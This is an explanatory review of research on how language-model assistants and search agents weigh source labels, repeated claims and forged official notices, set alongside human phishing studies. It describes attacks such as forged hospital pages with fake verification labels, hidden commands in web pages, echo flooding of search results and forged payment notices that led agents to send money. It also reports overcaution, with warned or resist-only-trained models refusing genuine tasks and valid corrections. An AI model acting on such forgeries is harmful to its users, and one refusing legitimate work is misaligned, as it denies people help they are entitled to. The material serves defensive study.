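For a source that is right 90% of the time, this is log 27, or about 3.3. A model that started with no idea, and so gave the answer a 25% chance, should end at 90%, and one that started at 75% should end at almost 99%. The models in the test didn't meet this standard, so telling a model that a check is 99% accurate doesn't guarantee that it will apply the right correction.

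Models respond to such statements, including false ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested false claims attributed to various sources. The higher the source's stated accuracy, the more often models followed its answer. Results presented as the official output of a lookup tool were especially influential, but most models were influenced nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had returned the same answer.

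This matters for any system that labels pages, because a forger can write labels too. The copied hospital page could include a false claim that an official registry has verified it. If a model gives that claim nearly as much weight as a real check, the training meant to stop the forgery will make it more convincing. The model must be able to tell the system's labels from text on the page.

A model can also rely too heavily on a correct label. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) found that fact-checking models properly used reliability labels to set their confidence and decide whether to search further, but also used them to decide whether a claim was true. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it examples to copy, could make this worse. Adding training examples with the labels swapped reduced the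 problem in a model with 4 billion parameters without lowering its accuracy. It is still unknown whether this works in larger models.

Swapping the labels addresses a real danger. The vaccine page on the CDC's genuine site would have passed an address check, and a model that judged claims by the label alone would have repeated its claim. But swapping can go too far, because a model that learned to ignore labels altogether would lose the only evidence that exposes a forged telephone number. The model should use the address label to determine who published a page, and still weigh the claim itself.

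### Training a model to resist repetition

Training can do more about repetition bias, because repeated text is visible in the input. Schuster and colleagues reduced this bias with distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher was the original Gemma-3-4B, and the student was the same model with a small set of extra adjustable parameters.

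Each training example had two versions. One contained two conflicting tables, and the other repeated one of those tables. The teacher saw only the version without repetition, while the student saw both. Training adjusted the student to minimise this loss, a number that measures its errors:

L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

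D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.70. The student gives it 0.65 without repetition, but only 0.40 when the table supporting B appears twice. The divergences are about 0.006 and 0.184, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.006 + 0.8 × 0.184, or about 0.15. Nearly all of the loss comes from the student's response to repetition, so training mainly corrects that response. The part weighted 0.2 penalizes changes to the student's ordinary preferences, and the researchers trained on that part alone for another 200 steps.

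They used 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables about 12 fictional subjects, attributed to newspapers and individuals. They then tested the model on 361 other subjects, with government agencies and social media users as the sources. The results below are averages over seven training runs.

| Comparison | Measure (points) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | Shift caused by repetition | 45.9 | 9.55 |
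| Government against no source | Preference for government | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | Shift caused by repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Government against social media | Preference for government | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the comparison with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, while 72.5% of the preference for government sources remained. The method also worked on kinds of sources absent from training. These figures come from training combined with a prompt to assess the sources' credibility, so training alone may achieve less.

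Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would also have worked on these tidy tables. Real pages are harder to compare, since ten sites can each word the same claim differently.

For impersonation, the larger problem is that the teacher supplies the model's existing preferences, not information about which sources are genuine. A student that learns to keep favoring tables headed "Civil Registry" will also favor them when a forger writes the heading. The method would make it harder for a forger to sway the model by posting the warfarin page five times, but the first copy would still benefit from Riverside's name.

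Newer work suggests that repetition causes errors differently in a full search. *EchoSpec* (2026) studied search agents trained by reinforcement learning, using questions that they otherwise got right. When the agents had retrieved the primary source, they followed the repeated claim in 27% to 39% of cases if it appeared once, and in 25% to 34% if it appeared eight times. Extra copies therefore made little difference once the agents had the primary source, but they often stopped searching before they found it.

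The study traced this to rewards based only on the final answer, which also made agents less likely to admit that they lacked support for an answer. Its training method also rewards agents for verifying claims and for declining to answer when appropriate, which brought consistent gains in agents built on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. This should help when the false claim appears on forums and the hospital's page contradicts it. It is less clear that it would help against a forged copy of the hospital's page, because an agent looking for the primary source could find the copy and stop looking.

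### Learning which sources are reliable

So far, something outside the model has supplied the labels. A model might instead learn during training which sources deserve trust. Ashkinaze and colleagues distinguish a model that misestimates how reliable a source is from one that estimates it well but doesn't use the estimate.

One study measured how accurately models rate news sites and how closely they follow their own ratings. Models rated each site before revising an answer. Their ratings correlated with established reliability scores at 0.41. The size of their revisions correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, but with the established scores at only 0.089. Training might teach a model to act on its ratings more consistently, but better ratings require knowledge of particular sites.

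A model could gain some of that knowledge in pre-training, the long first stage of learning from a huge collection of text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models learn more from sources that have been right before. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages.

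1. The model learned from statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two random strings, and from separate questions and answers about the aliases. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers. Statements with the other tag never did.
2. The model learned from new statements about new aliases, marked with the same two tags. This time there were no questions and answers to show which statements were right.

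Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. Nobody had told it to trust that tag, and doing so did not improve its performance on the second-stage training text. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. It became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

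The same habit could help a forger, because a trusted institution's name might lead a model to absorb a false statement, as a tag with a good record could. In another version, statements with the reliable tag were true 95% of the time and statements with the unreliable tag were false 95% of the time. The model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable one.

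Krasheninnikov and colleagues also raise the possibility of poisoning, in which conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings appear so often that an unreliable source looks consistent. The model can only compare a source with the rest of its training text, not with the facts.

These experiments used artificial data, and the cause of the effect is uncertain. One explanation is that training pushes the model towards a state in which learning a reliable statement also improves its answers to related questions. The researchers' measurements partly support this. In some tests, the effect vanished when they changed the statements' word order.

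Most importantly, the experiments concern what a model absorbs during training, not how it treats a page it reads during a search. When the researchers put the statements directly before the questions, as in a prompt, the model used them but showed no implicit meta-learning. A patient's chatbot also reads the Riverside page as text in its prompt.

### Web addresses in training text

In real training text, a document's web address could serve as the tag. Developers can put the address at the top of each document, which lets a model connect a text's quality with its origin. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested a simplified version in which seven-eighths of the training data was junk. Junk that resembled random facts greatly reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored. Adding a special marker to the useful documents, much like putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia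 paragraph, made up for part of the loss. The models learned which marked text was useful without being told.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) applied the idea to real web addresses, partly because collecting them took no extra work. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with addresses performed as well on later tests as one trained on 100 billion without them. Topic labels and broad quality scores made no noticeable difference.

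*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores sped up training about as much as web addresses did. A label seems to help when it makes fine distinctions between documents, so the speedup from addresses doesn't show that they teach models anything special about who can be trusted. None of these experiments measured whether a model trained this way would prefer the more reliable of two pages in a search.

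Another technique trains models to cite the documents they learned from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gave every training document an identifier, then fine-tuned the model to cite the right one with each answer. It tested the model on documents whose identifiers had appeared only in pre-training, so the model had seen no examples of answers citing them. This could help an investigator trace a false answer to a forged page, but it wouldn't prevent the false answer, because a model can cite a forgery as accurately as a genuine document.

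### Sources the model has never seen

A forger can register a new domain, such as riverside-hospitai.example, after a model's training has ended. The model then has no record of the domain and has to rely on what the address resembles. It may resemble a hospital's address in general or Riverside's in particular, and either resemblance helps the forger. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave extra weight to government agencies that didn't exist, based on their names alone.

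Models also don't necessarily treat unfamiliar sources with caution. In the second stage of training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included a third tag that had not appeared in the first. In one test, the model absorbed statements with this new tag better than statements with a familiar one, apparently even the tag that had always been reliable. The researchers could not explain this. The familiar reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages, so the result may depend on details of the training. It is still a reason not to assume that a model will distrust a source just because it is new.

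If developers trained a model to be wary of every unfamiliar web address, it would wrongly reject some genuine institutions, mostly new and small ones. A clinic that opened last month has no more history in the model's training text than a forged site set up last month, and small hospitals may barely appear there even after decades. Patients of these institutions also have the fewest other pages to consult. To tell the new clinic from the forgery, the model needs a current fact from outside its training, such as a health regulator's record of the clinic's official domain.

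## Can models learn to doubt forged notices without rejecting genuine ones?

A forged hospital notice can ask a patient to confirm an appointment, pay a deposit or go to a different entrance, just as a genuine one can. An assistant that can send payments or fill in forms may carry out the request. If a developer fine-tunes a model only on thousands of forged notices and trains it to decline every one, the easiest way for the model to get a perfect score is to decline all notices, because no training example penalises this. It would then also refuse to act when a hospital really has moved a clinic to another building.

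A test that contains only forgeries can't show whether a model also rejects genuine notices. Researchers therefore pair each forged notice with a genuine one that comes from the organisation it impersonates and calls for the same kind of action. A model that can tell the two apart acts only on the genuine one, while a model that has simply become warier rejects both.

### Models that could no longer be corrected

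Researchers studying persuasion faced this problem before anyone tested forged notices. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply earned a point for giving the right answer, plus a point for every right answer that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version learned only from examples of resisting wrong answers. Another, using persuasion-balanced training, learned equally from examples of resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones.

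Resist-only training made Llama-3.1-70B less likely to adopt misinformation, but also much less likely to accept valid corrections. On a test that contained only misleading arguments, the model adopted the misinformation 61% of the time before training, 15% after resist-only training and 23% after balanced training. On a test where half the arguments were valid corrections, it accepted 61.5% of the corrections before training, 13.7% after resist-only training and 68.7% after balanced training. Overall accuracy on this mixed test was 58% before training, 32% after resist-only training and 75% after balanced training.

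In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, with multiple-choice questions about safety and about professional knowledge. They argued with the model for three turns, pushing it towards a wrong answer if its first answer was right and towards the right answer if it was wrong. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Method | Misled, safety | Corrected, safety | Misled, knowledge | Corrected, knowledge |
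|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Prompt to be cautious | 81% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| Resist-only training | 1% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Balanced training | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

Balanced training worked well on the safety questions but much less well on the knowledge questions, where the model still abandoned 74% of its correct answers. A question about what a hospital advises is more like the knowledge questions than the safety questions.

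Some of the arguments in this test cited government agencies or major institutions. Citing an authority misled GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 8 points more often than simply asserting the wrong answer did. It also made them accept valid corrections 6 points more often. Smaller open-weight models changed their answers about as often after a bare assertion as after one that cited an authority.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a balanced model decides when to give way. They could predict with 96% accuracy whether Llama-3.1-8B would switch answers, using only the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it found more plausible. That could help it reject the false warfarin advice, but not a forged clinic telephone number.

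### False notices with genuine counterparts

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of paired test to official-looking notices. They used language models to write 196 false notices from fictional organisations, each with a harmless genuine counterpart from the same organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or login details, and the other 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed schedule, location or procedure.

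The researchers tested Gemini 3.6 Flash and four smaller open-weight models. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice called for, using simulated tools that could submit a form, send a payment, message contacts or add a calendar event. They counted a harmful action only when the model issued a complete tool call containing the harmful details. For genuine notices, they counted how often the model carried out the request correctly.

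Without any defence, the models carried out 72% of the harmful requests on average, from 29% for Gemini to 99% for Qwen3-14B. Even after giving a notice a low trust rating (3 or lower), models still acted on it 27% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

Gemini refused every false request for a payment or login details but carried out 48% of the false logistics requests, even though it rated the logistics notices only 1.7 out of 7 on average. The four open-weight models carried out 93% to 99% of the logistics requests. Some of these notices contained no sign of forgery, so no model could have identified them from the text alone. But a model that gives a notice such a low rating already has reason to doubt it, and could have asked the user to check before acting.

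Asking the models to rate a message first was a partial defence. When the researchers left the rating question out, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for payment and login requests. Gemini's rate rose from 29% to 48%. Ordinary users don't ask an assistant to rate a message first, so the figures without the rating better reflect everyday use.

### Real scams and rewritten notices

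The researchers also built tests from 104 claims that fact-checkers had rated false and 100 scam text messages. They kept the names of real organisations but replaced links, telephone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. The models therefore had to judge the messages by their wording and the names in them, without lookalike addresses as clues.

On average, the models carried out 77% of the harmful actions based on fact-checked claims and 70% of those based on text messages, close to the 72% for the invented notices. Gemini again did much better on familiar kinds of fraud, acting on 5% of the text scams but 45% of the fact-checked claims. The fact-checked set is a weaker test of how models respond to instructions, because only 30 of the 50 claims the researchers checked by hand included a specific instruction, compared with all 50 of the text messages they checked.

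To test whether notices that look less credible are less effective, Kanaan and colleagues added spelling mistakes, generic greetings and urgent capitals to 395 notices without changing what they claimed or requested. The models' average rating fell by almost a point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Models still acted on 65% of the rewritten notices they rated 1 or 2. The researchers also polished 152 of the real attacks to make them more convincing, but their detailed results concern the added scam cues.

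Training a model to recognise suspicious wording could therefore improve its ratings but barely change what it does, so the model also has to learn to act on its doubts.

### Commands and false claims

Web pages can mislead a model with commands or false claims, and each requires different training to resist. A command might be hidden text with an instruction to recommend a certain product. Developers can train a model to ignore commands on all pages, so it doesn't need to know whether a page is forged. The model loses little usefulness, because a real hospital rarely needs to give orders to a patient's chatbot.

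Such a simple rule wouldn't work for claims. If a model ignored every claim on hospital pages, it couldn't tell the patient what Riverside advises. It has to believe some claims and doubt others, so its training needs examples of both. A model's success at resisting commands is therefore poor evidence that it will resist false claims, as GPT-5's mixed results in the tests by Dong and colleagues showed.

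A hospital notice that reads "pay your deposit here" instructs the patient to pay and implies that the hospital really requested the money. If the patient then asks an assistant to pay, the instruction comes from the user. An assistant trained to ignore commands in documents and obey its user would send the payment even if the notice were forged.

Obedience to the user's order explains much of the harm, but not all of it. Kanaan and colleagues tested this in a variation with 391 notices, in which the user forwarded the message, listed the details a tool would need and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level. Gemini's rate dropped from 28% to 1%, but Qwen3-14B still acted on 65% of the notices.

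The models also completed fewer genuine tasks when the user gave no direct order, and the decline was similar in size. They had become less inclined to act in general rather than better at spotting false notices. Adding a sentence that explicitly allowed them to decline cut harmful actions by another 33 points but also reduced genuine ones.

### What a warning costs

The simplest defence was a 44-word warning that fraudsters often use urgent deadlines, account checks and fees. It included the instruction "Verify any such claim through an independent official channel before acting." The table shows how often the models carried out harmful and genuine requests after rating each notice, with and without the warning.

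| Model | Harmful, no warning | Harmful, warning | Genuine, no warning | Genuine, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Gemini took the fewest harmful actions after the warning, but it also stopped completing almost half of the genuine tasks it had completed before. For every 100 forged and 100 genuine notices, the warning prevented 22 harmful actions and the completion of 41 genuine tasks.

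Forgeries are much rarer outside a test, so the warning would block more genuine requests for each harmful action it prevented. If 1 in 200 notices were forged and the rates in the table still held, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions among 20,000 notices and block about 8,160 genuine requests. A fraudulent payment does more damage than a delayed form, and a user can repeat a genuine request after checking it. But few people would keep using an assistant that declined so often, and some would learn to override its refusals.

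The researchers also tried prebunking, which adds an example of a misleading message and explains what is wrong with it. In the main test, neither of two versions did better than the plain warning on any model. Reminding a model of its own rating reduced harmful actions by 16 points on average, about as much as the warning did.

Lower ratings didn't always mean better judgement either. In a separate test, an unrelated message made Gemma-2-27B rate misleading-style articles 0.19 points lower, which would look like progress on its own, but it also lowered ratings of genuine information by 0.30 points. The researchers therefore measured how often a model rated a random genuine item above a random misleading-style one, where chance is 50%. Gemma-2-27B's score fell from 75.5% to 67.9% after the unrelated message. However, when two people checked 150 of the supposedly misleading articles, they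 found that 114 were true and none was verifiably false.

Other studies report that warnings do little or no harm. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups of models that debated a question before voting. Some received a false passage as background. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when every model in the group had the false passage. When the passage was true or there was no passage, the warning changed accuracy by −6 to +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically clear.

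The task probably explains much of the difference. The debating models could answer without the passage, so they lost little by discounting it. An assistant handling a hospital notice usually has no other source for the appointment time or the payment address. The fraud warning also required models to verify claims before acting, but their tools could only submit, pay, message or schedule, so a model that took the warning literally had to decline.

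*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested a more specific briefing, which described the persuasion strategies found in 214,646 fact-checked claims and reminded the model that persuasion does not prove a claim false. That reminder matters for official notices because real hospitals also cite their authority and set deadlines. The briefed model was better at separating true claims from machine-written false ones about events after its training, but the gain averaged over all claims was not statistically significant.

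### Fine-tuning on pairs

Kanaan and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices and 249 genuine counterparts. The models learned to carry out the request in a genuine notice, and to respond to a false one by taking no action and giving a fixed sentence that advised the user to check through an official channel. The researchers trained a control model only on genuine requests.

The test set contained 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests. The figures for the control and the paired training are averages over three training runs.

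| Model and test | Measure | Untrained | Control | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | Harmful | 78% | 97% | 27% |
| | Genuine | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | Harmful | 92% | 98% | 71% |
| | Genuine | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | Harmful | 87% | 99% | 16% |
| | Genuine | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | Harmful | 94% | 99% | 44% |
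| | Genuine | 98% | 100% | 99% |

The best result came from Gemma without the rating question. Harmful actions fell by half, and the model still completed 99% of genuine requests. This is good evidence that training can reduce false acceptances without causing many false rejections, at least on these notices. The models learned from invented notices, but the improvement carried over to real scams.

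The result for Llama is less certain. Asking for a rating first made a large difference, although the training examples contained no rating question. Without the rating, Llama's results varied so much between runs that the researchers could not be sure that it had improved on the control.

In the control, training only on genuine requests made both models more willing to carry out harmful ones. Ordinary training in tool use could therefore weaken a model's resistance to forged notices unless the developer also includes forgeries.

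Adding a prebunking message to the trained models reduced harmful actions further, to 13% for Llama and 7% for Gemma. But correct actions on genuine requests fell to 76% and 72%, and the researchers advise against the combination.

### How closely must the pairs match?

The researchers print only one training pair in full. In the false notice, a university announces a sudden two-week closure and tells students to reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. or lose it. In the genuine one, the same university announces that registration is open for a volunteer fair. A model could separate the two by refusing anything with an urgent deadline and a threatened loss, so it might have learned to do that instead of judging authenticity.

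That rule would catch many scams, but it would fail when a hospital genuinely tells a patient to confirm by 5 p.m. or lose an appointment. It would also miss a calm forgery that changes only a telephone number. The web addresses in the example don't help, since both use the placeholder domain example.org. The other 248 pairs may differ from this one, but the high scores on genuine requests would be more convincing if the test had included genuine notices with urgent deadlines and serious consequences.

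Email research has found a similar weakness. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a phishing test in which 98.4% of the genuine emails linked to the same domain they came from, so telling a model to compare the two domains seemed to produce very few false rejections. False rejections rose sharply on genuine emails that linked to another domain, such as those hospitals send when they use an outside company for payments or bookings.

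A closer match for Riverside would be two notices with the same wording, deadline and request for payment, one pointing to the hospital's verified payment page and the other to a lookalike address. Because the style would be identical, a model could tell them apart only by using evidence of who sent them. If the system withheld that evidence, training could not teach the model to distinguish the two.

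### Training an agent to search past copies

*EchoSpec* used closely matched pairs to train search agents against repetition bias. The agents answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. They searched 21 million passages and saw three results per search. The researchers added up to eight paraphrased copies, or echoes, of a false claim. They also made true versions of the echoes by changing only the answer, so an agent could not learn to reject echoes by their style. The passage that settled the question, the primary evidence, usually stayed available.

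Eight search results repeating a false claim, enough to fill the first page, led agents to abandon 58% to 73% of the answers they had previously got right. The usual reward encourages agents to stop searching early. It gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one.

The method changes both the examples and the reward. It trains agents on five altered versions of the search collection:

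- extra paraphrases of the primary evidence, which leave the right answer unchanged
- echoes of a false claim, which also leave it unchanged
- echoes of the true claim, which the agent should not reject merely because they repeat
- an edited primary passage that gives a different answer, which becomes the new right answer
- deleted primary evidence, for which the agent should abstain

Training began with demonstrations. A larger model received hints about which articles led to the answer, and the researchers kept 3,582 successful searches, removed the hints and fine-tuned the agent on them. Reinforcement learning followed, with these rewards:

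| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, primary evidence found | 1 |
| Right answer, primary evidence not found | 0.25 |
| Correct abstention | 1 |
| Abstention when the question had an answer | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −λ |

The agent also earned a bonus for finding the primary evidence and the articles leading to it, whatever it answered. The penalty λ controls how sure an agent should be before answering. Suppose it has found the primary evidence, the question has an answer, and the agent's answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p)λ, while abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when:

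p > λ / (1 + λ)

The researchers set λ at 0.1, which gives a threshold of only 9%. That may suit trivia questions, but a developer of a medical assistant would want more certainty, and a threshold of 90% would require a λ of 9. In simpler training runs, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention on questions with deleted evidence from 31% to 45%, while accuracy on the unaltered collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

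The main results for Qwen2.5-7B compare no training, training with the usual reward, and the full method.

| Measure | Untrained | Usual reward | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overturned by eight false echoes | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Primary evidence found despite the echoes | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Overall accuracy with the echoes | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstention when the evidence was deleted | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |
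| Share of answers that were right on ordinary questions | 41.1% | 37.2% | 47.1% |

After training, false echoes overturned about half as many of the agent's right answers, but it still answered only one question in six correctly when it faced eight false echoes. Searching more did not protect as well as training. When another agent, Search-R1, had to search at least three times, false echoes still overturned 55.5% of its right answers. Both stages of training mattered. False echoes overturned 47.2% of Qwen's right answers after training with demonstrations alone, and 69.4% after reinforcement learning alone.

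The true echoes were a test of whether the agent had simply learned to distrust repetition. With eight true echoes, its accuracy fell from 51.7% before training to 44.2% after on one set of questions but rose slightly on the other, from 42.5% to 43.3%, so the loss in accuracy was modest and inconsistent. On the unaltered collection, accuracy rose by nearly 10 points on both sets.

Abstention was less selective. The trained Qwen agent declined 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing, but also 27.8% when it was available. A Llama-3.1-8B agent trained the same way did better, at 52.5% and 25.0%, but declining even a quarter of answerable questions would frustrate patients.

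The agents received no information about where a passage came from, and training made them more likely to accept what the primary passage stated, even after the researchers had edited it. The share of answers that followed the edited text rose from 7.9% to 13.5% on one set of questions and from 10.2% to 16.9% on the other. This is the right behaviour when a hospital updates its advice, but it does not protect against a forged copy of the hospital's page.

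## What have phishing studies shown about training people to spot impersonation?

Employers trained staff to spot forged messages long before anyone fine-tuned a model to do it. Most of that training concerns phishing, in which an attacker imitates a trusted organization to trick someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Phishing training has mostly worked badly, for reasons that only partly apply to models.

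### What people look at

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, asked 22 university staff and students to tell real websites from fake ones. The 19 scored sites included 7 genuine sites, 9 taken from real phishing attacks and 3 fakes that the researchers built with more advanced tricks. Participants knew to expect fakes, could click around each site, and explained their reasoning aloud. On average they judged 11.6 of the 19 correctly, compared with about 9.5 expected from guessing.

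The most successful fake was a copy of Bank of the West's home page at bankofthevvest.com, with two "v"s for the "w". It fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Most cited the page's content, and two mentioned an animated bear that they thought would be hard to copy. Six clicked on a security company's logo, which opened a genuine page about the real bank's certificate. They could have spotted the trick only by comparing the address on that page with the one in the address bar. Those fooled included a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security. Of the two who got it right, one saw the double "v" and the other noticed an old date on the page.

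Five participants judged sites by their content alone and never looked at the address bar. They got the five lowest scores.

People also rejected genuine sites. Seventeen of the 22 participants thought a real page from the broker E*Trade was fake, and half rejected a real Capital One login page. Both pages had a plain design and sat on another company's domain. Participants tended to treat rich design as a sign of authenticity, although design is the easiest thing for a forger to copy. *Deceit and Deception*, a larger study, reports that an address such as www-wellsfargo.com could still seem authentic if it matched the page's content. Pages that heavily emphasized security seemed less authentic, so a real bank that often warns customers about fraud may look more suspicious than a forger who doesn't.

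Dhamija and colleagues found no significant link between how well people spotted fakes and their age, education or hours at a computer, but 22 people are too few to rule one out. The study also used browsers from 2005. Still, people who aren't expecting fakes would probably do worse than the participants, who knew to look for them.

### A trial with almost 20,000 hospital staff

The best evidence on workplace training comes from Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, one a month for eight months. Anyone who clicked the link failed that month's test and saw a web page. The hospital system randomly assigned staff to five groups, which differed only in what that page contained:

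- an error message, for the control group
- general advice about phishing
- a general question-and-answer exercise
- advice about the email the person had just clicked on
- a question-and-answer exercise about that email

Across the ten emails, about 12% of trained staff clicked on average, 1.7 percentage points less than in the control group. The table shows five of the emails, with the range of click rates across the four trained groups.

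| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Some staff who avoided the early emails clicked on later ones, and by the end 56% of staff had clicked at least once. The compulsory annual security course made no visible difference, since staff who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

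The effect was small partly because only people who clicked, typically about 10% of recipients, saw any training. Even then, more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them.

People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who were offered one but didn't finish it. For the pages of plain advice, each additional session completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. The training may not have caused either difference, because staff chose whether to finish, and only people who had failed several tests could complete several sessions.

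The trial counted clicks on fake emails but not on genuine ones, so it does not rule out that trained staff became slightly warier of every email, as the models did when Kanaan and colleagues added a fraud warning.

### Why other studies found larger gains

Many earlier studies reported that training worked well. Christian Dameff, one of the researchers in the San Diego trial, described the typical laboratory study to SC Media: "Pull in some grad students, test 'em, train 'em, test 'em again." Volunteers in a laboratory pay attention, and in one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, they spent 15 minutes on the training, far longer than almost anyone at the hospital did. The improvement also faded after four or five months in some studies and after one month in another.

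Some workplace studies found large gains too, but two of them tracked the same staff over time without an untrained group for comparison. Their failure rates could have fallen because the emails got easier to spot, not because staff got better at spotting them. If the San Diego hospital had sent everyone the vacation email in January and the password email in June, its failure rate would have fallen from about 31% to 2% without any training. A third study, of 19,000 employees, adjusted for the differences between emails but did not assign training at random.

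Randomised trials in real workplaces are much less encouraging. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that the trained ones clicked more often. In a later, smaller trial, the same team found a modest benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well, so the reminder may have helped more than the lesson.

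Together these results show that phishing training, as employers usually deliver it, does little, but they don't rule out that an attentive person could learn to spot forgeries.

### Why browser identity indicators failed

Browser makers tried to show users who owned a website. A company that passed extra checks could get an Extended Validation certificate, and the browser would then display its legal name beside the web address. The checks were supposed to stop a forger who copied a bank's site from getting a certificate in the bank's name, so users were meant to recognize the copy by the missing name.

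In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) at Google tested whether people noticed when the browser's address bar stopped showing a website's company name. For two weeks in January 2019, they hid the name from 1% of users of Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who could still see it. Each group contained millions of browsers. People who couldn't see the name spent about as long on pages, and they submitted forms and let the browser fill in their card details about as often. The only clear change across sites was that they clicked less on the part of the address bar where the name had been, and some clicks there may have been accidental.

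The sites were genuine and their addresses were correct, so the experiment imitates a perfect copy at an address that nobody would question. In a survey, the same team tested a wrong address by showing 1,180 Americans a picture of a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, which belongs to tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the website, 85% said it was Google. The researchers tried seven designs for the address bar, most meant to draw attention to the registrable domain, and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about logging in.

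The indicator depended on people noticing, while they were busy with something else, that the company name was missing from the address bar. Even when a name appeared, it could confuse them. The finance site mint.com displayed the name of its legal owner, "Intuit Inc." One security researcher obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", and another obtained one for a new "Stripe, Inc.", registered in a different US state from the well-known payments company. In August 2019, *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) announced that Chrome would move the name from the address bar to a panel that opens when a user clicks the padlock.

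The padlock is even weaker evidence of identity, since forgers can easily get one. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, cites a security company's estimate that 82.7% of phishing attacks in early 2021 used certificates.

Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user when an address looks suspicious, for example because it closely resembles a popular site's address. A warning has to be well designed to work. In the 2006 study, 15 of the 22 participants clicked "OK" on a certificate warning without reading it, but later redesigns have led more people to turn back.

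### Password managers and security keys

Some tools protect people without relying on their judgment. A password manager stores a patient's Riverside password with the hospital's domain and offers to fill it in only there. It won't offer the password at riverside-hospitai.example, however closely that site copies the real one.

A security key, a small device that a person plugs in or taps to log in, offers more protection. It creates a separate credential for each website. When the patient logs in, the browser gives the key the site's actual domain, and the key responds only with the credential for that domain, so the forger can't reuse a response from one domain to log in at another.

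Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with limited money would probably gain more from password managers and security keys than from training, although these tools have usability problems. A patient can still bypass a password manager by typing the password into the fake page. A security key protects against this only if the hospital doesn't also accept a weaker login method.

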